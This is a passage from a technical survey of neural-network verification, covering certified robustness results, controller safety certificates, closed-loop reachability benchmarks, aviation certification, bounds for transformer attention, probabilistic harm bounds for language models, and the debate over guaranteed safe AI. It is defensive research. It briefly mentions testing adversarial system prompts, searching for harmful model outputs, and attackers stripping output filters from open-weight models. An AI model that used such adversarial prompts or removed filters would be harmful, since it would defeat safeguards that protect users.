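The table gives results for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Certified training minimises a provable upper limit on the network's worst-case error.

| Data and radius | Network and training | Mean time | Proven robust | Undecided |
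|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 4,804 neurons, certified | 3.5 s | 95.62% | 0 |
| Digits, 0.1 | 4,804 neurons, adversarial | 136 s | 92.79% | 3.00% |
| Digits, 0.1 | 48,064 neurons, certified | 46 s | 97.26% | 0.01% |
| Digits, 0.1 | 500 neurons, certified | 312 s | 69.19% | 16.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small convolutional, certified | 22 s | 49.80% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual, 107,496 neurons, certified | 15 s | 22.40% | 0.31% |

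Verifying the first network took about ten hours on eight processor cores, and the verifier found counterexamples for 27 images on which a standard attack had failed. The second network has the same layers but took 39 times as long. On average, 546 of its neurons were unstable, compared with 121 in the first. The smallest network was the slowest to verify because 298 of its 500 neurons were unstable.

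Ladner and colleagues report the latest full-test-set results for Kaulen's six robustly trained classifiers. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the proven share rose from 49.8% in 2017 to 66.0% for the standard network, and accuracy rose from 60.9% to 83.5%. At 8/255, the proven share rose from 22.4% to 35.5%, and accuracy from 27% to 57%. Better training and better verifiers both contributed, but these figures cannot separate their effects.

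The share of inputs left undecided was higher for Kaulen's six networks (between 1.3% and 14.3%) than for the CIFAR-10 networks of 2017 (about 0.3%), but Kaulen's networks are harder to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per input, the timeouts alone took 1.5 machine-days at 1.3% and 16.6 at 14.3%. Jia and Rinard's binarised networks remain the quickest to verify, at half an hour for all of CIFAR-10, but their accuracy is poor.

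Most papers on new verification methods avoid this work by testing a sample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses 40 to 53 CIFAR-10 images per network. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, uses 100 images for a network with 512 neurons but only ten for some larger ones. Samples of this size are enough to compare two verifiers, but they give only a rough idea of how robust a network is.

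### From a verified share to new inputs

If the test images are a random sample of the images the model will receive, the share proven robust estimates the share among new images. For the first network in the table, 95.62% of 10,000 images gives a 95% confidence interval of about 95.2% to 96.0%. With 53 images and a share of 60%, the interval would run from 47% to 73%. Undecided images add uncertainty that a larger sample would not remove. Because of them, the true share among the test images for the adversarially trained digit network could be anywhere from 92.8% to 95.8%.

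Even if a verifier proved all 10,000 test images robust, we could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images lack the property. That bound also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the test images, which is often false. A camera in use records weather, dirt and objects that are missing from the test set, and proofs about the test images can't correct for that.

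Proofs about individual test images give only a statistical estimate for new images. To prove anything about a particular new image, the system would have to run the verifier when the image arrives. The verifier doesn't need the correct label, since it can check that every image within ε gets the same answer as the new one. But a camera that takes 30 pictures a second allows 0.033 seconds for each, and verification took 0.18 seconds even for the binarised CIFAR-10 networks. A successful check would also establish only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

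### Proving a property for every state of a controller

Controllers with few inputs can be verified without sampling, because one property can cover every state the machine might be in. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) points out that safe control requires this coverage. The machine moves from state to state, so a guarantee that holds only near one state is of little use.

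A common approach is to train a second network, called a safety certificate, that assigns a number V(x) to each state x. Suppose a cart is at position x on a track that ends at −2 and 2, and at every step the controller moves it halfway back to the centre. Take V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, which equals |x| − 1. The verifier has to prove two statements for every x:

if V(x) ≤ 0, then |x| ≤ 2

if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x − 0.5x) ≤ 0

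The first holds because V(x) ≤ 0 means |x| ≤ 1, so the cart is on the track. The second holds because the next position is 0.5x, which is closer to the centre. Together, the two statements guarantee that a cart that starts with V(x) ≤ 0 still has V(x) ≤ 0 after every step, so it never leaves the track.

The 2024 paper collected nine control tasks of this kind, trained a certificate for each and verified all nine by mixed integer programming. Cersyve, the competition benchmark that grew out of this work, has 12 instances with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues list a total time budget of 0.3 hours, or about 90 seconds per instance. PICID settled 16 of 20 Cersyve queries, not counting its two rejected proofs.

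A Lyapunov function gives a stronger guarantee. It must fall at every step until the machine reaches its target, so the machine cannot circle at a safe distance forever. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests whether such a function falls everywhere in a ring of states around the target of a simulated drone. The ring excludes the target, where the function cannot fall further. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 instances.

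The solve rates are high, but the networks are tiny, and the proofs depend on a model of how the machine moves. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in LSNC-ReLU this model is a small ReLU network trained to approximate a drone's equations of motion in two dimensions. One of the nine tasks from 2024, which involves a robot dog, also uses a fitted network. Where the approximation is poor, the real machine can leave the safe set even if every proof is correct.

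### Why nobody has defined "all images of a stop sign"

No useful classifier is robust on every possible image. A classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries between its classes, and two almost identical images on either side of a boundary get different labels. A robustness property for a whole image space therefore has to specify which images it covers.

An engineer can define a set of inputs for an aircraft controller by giving ranges for the intruder aircraft's distance and approach speed. The corresponding set for stop signs would have to include every photograph of a stop sign, even if the sign is bent, half hidden by a branch, or seen in rain or at dusk, and exclude everything else. People can recognise such photographs but cannot define the set with inequalities over pixels. An exact definition would itself be a perfect stop-sign detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

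Work on traffic signs therefore still starts from one given picture. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their tool, ViTaX, selects the pixels that most affect the choice between "stop" and "60". It then proves that changing these pixels by up to ε cannot raise the score for "60" to that of "stop". This focuses verification on the error that matters most, but the proof covers only one photograph, with all other pixels fixed.

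Another approach describes images by a few numbers. In the competition's LinearizeNN benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The network, taken from the earlier paper *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, joins an image generator to the controller, so it has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A property can cover whole ranges of these inputs, and its proof holds for every image the generator produces from them. Those images may not include what a real camera would record. Tjeng and colleagues identified choosing a realistic set of images as an open problem in 2017, and faster solvers do not help with it.

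### How errors build up in a control loop

A property that covers every state may still concern only one decision. A collision can result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable, so closed-loop verification follows the controller and the machine together over time. It starts from a set of possible initial states and bounds the controller's possible outputs for them. It then uses these bounds and the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could be in at the next decision, and repeats the process from that set.

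Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess carries over to the next step, where it can grow quickly. For the cart on the track, the next position is x − c, where x is the current position and the correction c is 0.5x. If x lies between −1 and 1, then c lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a method that tracks only these ranges puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because the controller always pushes the cart towards the centre. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58 and the true range is about ±0.001.

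Practical tools avoid this mistake by describing the correction as a function of x, so that x − 0.5x simplifies to 0.5x. The linear bounds on each neuron and the approximations of the motion between decisions still introduce smaller errors. These errors can compound, because a larger set of states makes more neurons unstable, which loosens the bounds and enlarges the next set. The usual remedy is to split the initial set into small boxes and follow each box separately.

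### Closed-loop results from 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly "friendly competition" for closed-loop verification, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on the same server. The table shows how long three of the tools took to verify six of the properties, and includes a seventh that none of them could verify. A dash means the tool did not verify the property for the full set of initial states.

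| System | Neurons in controller | Time covered | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Car steering to a goal | 500 | 10 s | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Rotation of a rigid body | 192 | 3 s | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 128 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
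| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 128 | 6 s | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | – |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 192 | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 s | 40 | – | – | – |

The fourth tool, immrax, is not in the table because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It therefore analyzes a different system and sometimes reaches a different verdict. The other three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates 20 times a second, while immrax found that the same controller fails with continuous updates.

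No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so these networks are much smaller than those verifiers can handle in isolation. Running times depend heavily on how many boxes the tool needs. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could verify it only after shrinking each range of initial values by a factor of 100. For the robot, CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes with standard training and 25 with robust training. CORA was about 180 times faster on the robustly trained controller than on the standard one.

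Two benchmarks remained unsolved for the full set of initial states. One is spacecraft docking, where the property sets a speed limit that rises with the spacecraft's distance from its target. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, and the tools handle such nonlinear conditions poorly. The other is balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA verified it in 227 seconds with each initial range reduced to 40% of its width. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, but JuliaReach became faster. For example, its proof about one second of a double pendulum's motion took 14 minutes, down from 40.

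VerticalCAS, the aircraft benchmark, is a closed-loop system in which one of nine networks advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend or do neither. The property to verify is that two aircraft never come within 100 feet of each other vertically during ten advisories. For a pilot who always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved the property at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. For a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, only the slowest of these four descents is safe. Each run took less than half a second. No tool covered every sequence of choices a pilot could make, so the safety results assume a pilot who follows one fixed rule.

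All of these proofs cover only a fixed period. A proof about the quadrotor's first five seconds, for example, does not cover the sixth. A valid safety certificate covers any length of time, but finding one is difficult, since the certificate trained for a controller can fail even if the controller is safe.

### What aviation certification asks for

Aviation has the most detailed plans for using such proofs. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for machine learning. EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which means evidence, from data collection to the finished product, that a trained component meets its requirements. Formal methods can supply part of that evidence, mainly on whether the trained model behaves stably.

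The report's main example is a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins also entered three such networks in the verification competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the company's motivation was that developers must show the absence of unintended functions to get approval. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and read 400 to 800 numbers, mostly sensor measurements from recent time steps. The benchmark has three types of property:

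- Robustness: the estimate stays close to its original value when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when measurements shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then: whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

These requirements are sensible, but a network that answers "500 hours" to every input would be robust and never move in the wrong direction. Only the if-then properties could rule out such a network, and writing them requires an engineer who knows the right answer for a whole range of inputs. The robustness and monotonicity properties also apply only around points drawn at random from a test set.

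A certifier needs much more than these properties. The requirements have to be right, the training data has to represent the conditions of use, and the estimates have to be accurate on new components. The program on the aircraft has to compute the same function as the verified network, and the rest of the system has to handle the network's errors. Verifying a trained network helps little with most of these.

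The required failure rates are also far lower than a verified test set can demonstrate. For failures that could destroy an aircraft, regulators expect a rate below about one in a billion flight hours. No practical amount of testing can demonstrate that, which is a good reason to want proofs. But even if proofs succeed around all 10,000 sampled inputs, up to about 3 in 10,000 new inputs could lack the property. Only a property that covers the whole range of operating conditions avoids this dependence on a sample, and so far engineers can write and prove such properties mainly for small controllers.

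## Transformers and language models

The controllers that engineers can verify over a whole range of operating conditions are small ReLU networks. Language models are far larger, and their transformer architecture also multiplies input-dependent numbers together. Recent proofs cover transformers with a few layers, or individual parts of larger ones. For models of commercial size, researchers have mostly turned to other questions, such as how likely a model is to give a bad answer to one fixed prompt.

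### What attention computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or image patches, and represents each as a list of numbers. An attention head lets tokens exchange information. It computes three shorter lists from every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each token a score s. The softmax function turns the n scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

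aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer combines several heads with a small feed-forward network. It also uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation.

Once each neuron in a ReLU network is fixed as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear. Products, exponentials and divisions cannot be made linear by splitting them into a finite number of cases.

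### Why bounds on a product loosen

Suppose one number q from the query and one number k from the key each lie between −1 and 1. Bound propagation needs flat upper and lower limits on qk. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work with two upper limits, which here become

qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ −q + k + 1

At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but both limits give 1. If the two ranges have half-width r instead of 1, the error at the centre is r², so a perturbation ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

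The limits also don't account for the dependence between q and k. For example, let q = x and k = −x, where the input x is between −1 and 1. The product is −x², which never exceeds 0. The first limit becomes 2x + 1 and the second becomes 1 − 2x, and each has a maximum of 3. Their average is 1, and no other weighted average of the two has a lower maximum.

Splitting at x = 0 settles this small example because a product of numbers with opposite signs is never positive. But in general, halving the range of q only halves the error at the centre. Unlike a ReLU neuron, which becomes exact after one split, a product stays inexact after any number of splits.

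An earlier verifier for transformers always used the first limit. BuFFeT, the tool from Liu and colleagues, chooses a mixture for each product, much as α,β-CROWN chooses the slope of a neuron's lower line, and improves all the mixtures by gradient descent.

Errors in the bounds on individual products add up when a transformer computes an attention score. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, computes each score by adding 64 products and dividing the sum by 8. If the bound on each product is off by 0.1, the bound on the score can be off by 0.8. The bound on the exponential inside the softmax can then be off by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.8).

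### Softmax and layer normalisation

If an attention head gives two tokens scores between −1 and 1, each token's weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens have the value 1, the head always outputs exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately gets an output range of 0.24 to 1.76.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removes this error. It proves that, for fixed values, the output is largest when the tokens with the largest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. A verifier can therefore sort the n tokens by value and compare about n combinations of scores instead of 2^n. This gives the tightest bound possible from the score ranges alone, but it cannot use any connection between the scores. The method raised the share of images verified on small attention models for digits, clothing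 and CIFAR-10 photographs.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the product of query and key makes attention hard to verify. If the token that supplies the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case of one attention head in polynomial time. If that token may also vary within a box, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. The softmax is the same in both cases, so the hardness must come from the product.

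Layer normalisation is another source of error in a verifier's bounds. GPT-2 small represents each token by 768 numbers. If the change to a token can have a total length of at most ρ, one number can change by ρ only if the others stay fixed. A verifier that bounds each squared deviation separately allows all of them to change by ρ at once. Ataei calculates that this overestimates the quadratic part of the change in variance by a factor of 767.

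### What people have verified

The table gives recent results in which a verifier analyzes a transformer's weights for a whole region of inputs. The parameter counts for the sentence classifiers are calculated from their layer sizes and exclude the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | What may vary | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
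| The verification competition's vision transformers (α,β-CROWN) | 2 or 3 | 68,000–76,000 | Every colour value, by 1/255 | 123 of 200 proven, 77 open | Limit of 100 s |
| Sentence classifier (BuFFeT) | 6 | About 9 million | One word's embedding | Provable ε up to 3.6 times that of the earlier method | 974 s on average |
| TinyBERT (BuFFeT) | 4 | About 5 million | One word's embedding | Provable ε up to 2.7 times that of the earlier method | 281 s on average |
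| Single heads of GPT-2 small (Ataei) | Part of one | About 200,000 per head | Every token, by 0.1% of its length | Error below 10% of the output's range in all 720 cases | Median of 22 s |

The competition's vision transformers are simplified. They have few layers and, Kaulen and colleagues report, only three attention heads. They also use batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers after training, so it is linear and adds no error. One network cuts each photograph into four patches and the other into 16. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The smallest model in the original work on vision transformers has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The competition's larger image generators also include vision transformers, but only five inputs vary in them.

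BuFFeT's models are simplified too, since their normalisation leaves out the variance. They classify film or business reviews as positive or negative. For each of 140 tasks per model, the tool searched for the largest ε at which it could prove that the classification stays the same, so there is no share of proven properties to report. BuFFeT is sound but incomplete. Both the error of its bounds and its running time grow with depth. On two graphics processors, the average running time for film reviews rose from 6 seconds with one layer to 102 with three and 974 with six.

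A proof of this kind may also have little relevance to real language, because the allowed region is a set of points around a word's embedding, and most of those points are not words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful replacements. If ε is small, the proof could cover none of the word's synonyms.

Ataei tests a trained language model without simplifying it, but only one head at a time. The next table gives the typical error of four methods on the same heads, with five tokens of context. The error is how far a method overestimates the output's maximum, as a percentage of the output's actual range.

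| Allowed change per token | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

CROWN and α-CROWN are the methods α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds, without its case splitting. If every token may change by 1%, their error on a single attention head is about twice the output's range. Ataei's method bounds the whole head in one optimisation problem instead of bounding one operation at a time. It was more accurate in every case, but took 22 seconds, while α-CROWN took less than one.

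GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and the errors grow from layer to layer. Ataei also ran CROWN on the nonlinear part of one layer's effect on a head in the next, and the bounds were roughly 100 times too large. Tight bounds for a whole model remain an open problem, even for GPT-2 small, which is seven years old and has 124 million parameters.

### One prompt instead of a region

Prompts are sequences of tokens, so another natural property would cover every prompt up to some length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. Verification becomes feasible only for sets with a compact description, such as a fixed question followed by any valid date. The paper also argues against training a model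 so that its output can never change faster than a fixed rate. Attention works by reacting strongly to a few tokens, and a global limit weakens that ability too much to justify the small guarantees it provides.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a language model's answer to a fixed prompt satisfies a given property. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to every complete answer. BEAVER starts from an empty answer, always extends the most probable unfinished one, and passes each finished answer to a program that checks the property.

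Suppose the property is that the answer contains no e-mail address. After some time, finished answers without an address have a total probability of 0.55, those with an address have 0.25, and unfinished answers have 0.20. The probability of an answer without an address is then between 0.55 and 0.75. If the user requires at least 0.8, BEAVER has already proved that the prompt is too risky.

The models in the evaluation had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, far more than in any other work in this section. This was possible because BEAVER does not analyze the weights. It runs the model on one concrete text after another, so a larger model only makes each run require more computation. The length of the answers limits the method. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, a 100-token answer that always uses the most probable token has a probability of about 0.00003.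 If no other answer is more likely, covering half of the total probability takes at least about 19,000 answers.

It is therefore much easier to prove a prompt risky than safe. A proof that 99.9% of the probability falls on harmless answers has to account for at least that much of it, whereas a few likely bad answers can disprove the claim. On tests for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. BEAVER was also used to verify adversarial system prompts drawn at random from a collection. For every model and task, at least 42% of that collection was risky, with 95% confidence.

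Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look for rare harmful answers. Plain sampling finds few of them. If 1,000 sampled answers contain no harmful one, the upper limit on the probability of harm is

1 − 0.005^(1/1000) ≈ 0.5%

at 99% confidence, and the lower limit is 0. Pushing the upper limit below one in a million would take about 5.3 million harmless samples. Nazeri and colleagues therefore steer the search towards harmful answers, using a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless examples. They then add up the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the harmful answers they find. This sum is a valid lower limit even if the direction was badly chosen. It can prove that a model is dangerous, but never that it is safe.

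### The 105.8-million-parameter claim

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, June 2026) claimed to have scaled verification to "production-size models". The model it tested has 105.8 million parameters and helps plan the transport of aircraft parts on Airbus Beluga cargo planes. It takes as input 23,840 numbers describing 821 jigs, the frames that hold the parts, and scores ten possible actions for each jig. On ten problems with ε = 0.05, the tool proved four robust and found counterexamples for the other six, in 2.6 seconds each on average.

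The model is a feed-forward ReLU network that runs several times on its own intermediate results. It has no attention, so it is not a transformer, and it has fewer parameters than the competition's VGG-16 classifier.

Veriphi first tries quick gradient attacks. If they fail, it computes bounds with the library that α,β-CROWN is built on. The paper describes no case splitting, so the method is sound but incomplete, although it resolved all ten problems. The results on digit images also suggest that there was no splitting, because α-CROWN and β-CROWN both verified 65% of the images, and β-CROWN improves on α-CROWN only when there are splits.

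It is less clear what the four proofs establish. Deshmukh and colleagues define only one criterion, that the lower limit on one score exceeds the upper limits on the others, which means that the preferred action stays the same. They write that the model keeps satisfying constraints such as flight capacity when delays and demand shift by 5%, but an unchanged action does not guarantee this. If the perturbation makes the cargo heavier, the same loading plan can exceed a weight limit that it met before.

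The reported peak memory use of 380 megabytes is also odd, because 105.8 million weights take 423 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. The weights may have been stored at lower precision, or the measurement may have missed some of the memory used. With only ten problems, a result of four in ten is compatible with a true share from 12% to 74%.

A fast incomplete method proved that a large but simple network's preference was unchanged on four inputs. This is a useful test of the software, but it is weak evidence about production systems and no evidence about transformers.

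According to its maker in October 2026, Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. That is about 10,000 times as many as the logistics model and over 100,000 times as many as BuFFeT's six-layer classifier. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty, but large language models also have more layers and much longer inputs, both of which loosen the bounds. Storage would also be a problem, because at two bytes per weight, the weights alone need 27 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Dividing the work among processors, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin did with two, helps with storage but doesn't tighten the bounds.

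### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for exact methods, because it only needs to run them. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. They add random noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy and return the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the answer cannot change within a distance of

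σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is 1.16. Distance here means the length of the whole change, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Cohen's team guaranteed the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet photographs within a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 colour values, shifts each value by a third of a brightness level. The guarantee covers the noisy voting procedure, not the original network, so the user has to deploy the procedure and run the network thousands of times per input. Because p is estimated from samples, there is a small chance that the guarantee is false.

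Conformal prediction takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a program draws 999 random inputs from the allowed region and records the worst output. The chance that one more random input produces a worse output is at most 1 in 1,000, regardless of the network's internals. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tool NNV includes such a method for networks and input regions that are too large for its exact analysis. The guarantee is reasonable for sensor noise but of little use against an attacker, who does not pick inputs at random.

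### Proofs built from an explanation

A verifier treats the weights as arbitrary numbers, although training may have given them a structure that a proof could exploit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tests this idea on single-layer transformers that have no feed-forward part and are trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network's weights compute. In these transformers, the explanation is that the attention head attends to the largest number and copies it.

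There are about 17 million sequences of four numbers between 0 and 63, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The explanation allows a shorter proof. Because an attention score depends only on the query number and the number being scored, a program can check how much higher the head scores the largest number than a smaller one for every combination of query number, largest number and smaller number. This takes about 262,000 checks. The shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the true one because it assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

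The main obstacle is the small, patternless numbers that remain in the weights once the explanation has accounted for the pattern. A proof has to allow for the errors they cause all shifting the result in the worst direction. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound from one step of the computation to the next. They suggest that future work might settle for a guarantee about typical errors, which would not strictly be a proof.

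The approach has an advantage over local robustness because it bounds accuracy over all inputs. But it needs a task with a known right answer and an explanation that somebody has already found. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations. A good explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. Grading explanations may turn out to be the method's best use, because the original work did not cover feed-forward layers or layer normalisation, and large language models have both.

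### Verifying something small next to the model

One can also leave the large model unverified and prove that a small program catches its mistakes. For example, a language model could propose each correction c for the cart on the track from −2 to 2. A checker accepts the proposal only if the next position, x − c, lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise, the checker moves the cart halfway back to the centre. A cart that starts between −1 and 1 never leaves that range, whatever the model proposes. The proof takes two lines and does not depend on the model's size.

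The SafeNLP benchmark takes a related approach, in which verifiers check only the small sentence classifier and not the language model that produces its input. The guarantee is weaker here because the proof assumes that the language model's embeddings represent the sentence properly.

A checker can only enforce what it can compute. It can easily check that the cart is between −1 and 1, but not that an answer won't help anyone commit fraud. Wadhwa and colleagues also object that when a model's weights are public, an attacker can remove the filter.

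### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to very capable systems using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. In the cart example, the world model is the rule that the next position is x − c, and the specification is that the cart stays on the track.

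Proponents would avoid having to verify a trillion weights by having a powerful system write a plan, a program or a small controller, together with a proof that it is safe. A simple checker would then confirm the proof. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is usually much easier, so the search can be left to the untrusted system. Proponents also expect AI to help write the specifications and world models, which would take people too long. A world model can include uncertainty, for example by giving a range for the wind instead of one value, and the proof then holds for the whole range.

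Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world and guarantees nothing where the world differs from the model. Engineers can describe a cart or an aircraft well enough, he argues, but nobody can describe a human body or a society in enough detail to prove that a new molecule or a persuasive message will do no harm, and the most serious risks from AI are of that kind. More computing power would not supply the missing knowledge or measurements.

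The verification work on smaller systems gives Dickson some support. The drone benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a fitted network, no one has a formula for "all images of a stop sign", and Wadhwa's team states that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A proponent can reply that aviation engineers also rely on imperfect models, with safety margins, and still achieve very low accident rates. That reply is much weaker for a system that talks to millions of people than for machines with well-understood physics, where it is strongest.

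Measured running times bear on only part of this dispute. They are strong evidence against any plan that depends on proving properties of a large model's weights with current methods, since those methods can't yet carry tight bounds all the way through a small language model from 2019. They favour plans with small verified controllers, where proofs often take seconds. They don't show whether future AI systems will find proofs that today's solvers miss, although the worst-case hardness results would still apply. They also don't bear on Dickson's objection, because the time a proof takes doesn't affect whether the fitted network matches the drone's real motion.

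## Whether a reported proof can be trusted at scale

Speeds and solve rates count only if the verdicts are right, because a program that printed "proven" for every instance would be faster than any real verifier and could handle networks of any size. In one of two sets of results that Kaulen and colleagues published for the 2025 competition, SobolBox, which only samples inputs, was credited with solving 93.5% of the 1,080 SafeNLP instances, more than PyRAT or CORA. It earned points for 795 proofs. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 properties, so at most 433 can be true, and at least 362 of SobolBox's proofs were wrong.

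### Two rules for accepting a counterexample

The false proofs earned points because of how the organisers checked counterexamples. They ran the network on each one again on their own machine, and sometimes got a slightly different output from the tool's, because different hardware rounds differently. They had not noticed this in earlier years, so they published the results under two rules:

- Exact rule: a counterexample counts only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine.
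- Tolerance rule: it also counts if it comes within one millionth of violating the property there.

Suppose a tool finds an image on which the score for "60 km/h" exceeds the score for "stop" by 0.0000003, but on the organisers' machine "stop" leads by 0.0000004. Under the exact rule, the image is not a counterexample, so another tool that reported the property as proven keeps its 10 points. The tolerance rule counts the image as a counterexample, so that tool loses 150 points.

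The table gives the number of wrong verdicts in the regular track, including counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply.

| Tool | Exact rule | Tolerance rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Each tool's whole increase comes from a single benchmark. For CORA and NeuralSAT, that benchmark is SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed to catch unsound verifiers. All 50 of its properties are false, and the counterexamples are hard to find with standard attacks. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proven, and CORA reported 18. Under the exact rule, both tools earned points for these proofs, while α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples to the same properties.

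On CIFAR-100, NNV ranked first under the exact rule by reporting 190 of 200 properties as proven. Under the tolerance rule, 19 of these were wrong and it ranked last. α,β-CROWN had found 29 counterexamples and NNV had left only ten properties open, so at least 19 of the 190 proofs had to contradict a counterexample. NNV's conformal method, whose guarantee covers only random inputs, may have produced these verdicts, since NNV proved nothing on the similar TinyImageNet benchmark.

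The tolerance rule can unfairly count a correct proof as wrong if the property holds by less than a millionth. This may have happened to PyRAT, which is designed to allow for rounding but got two penalties on MetaRoom, where the camera moves by tiny distances. The tolerance rule is still the safer one to rely on. On SoundnessBench it gives the verdicts that the proposers know to be right, whereas the exact rule counts 30 false proofs as correct. A property that holds by less than a millionth on one machine may also fail on the next, so a user loses little by treating it as unproven.

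Neither rule can show that a verdict is right. Of the 171 CIFAR-100 proofs that NNV kept under the tolerance rule, at least 71 concern properties that α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor refute. Those proofs count as correct because no tool found a counterexample. The same caution applies to α,β-CROWN's clean record. Its result on SoundnessBench is reassuring, but would be more so if the benchmark came from another team.

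### The network on paper and the network in use

A verifier can give a wrong result because of its own rounding errors or bugs. Even a correct result about the mathematical network may not hold for the deployed program, which can compute something slightly different.

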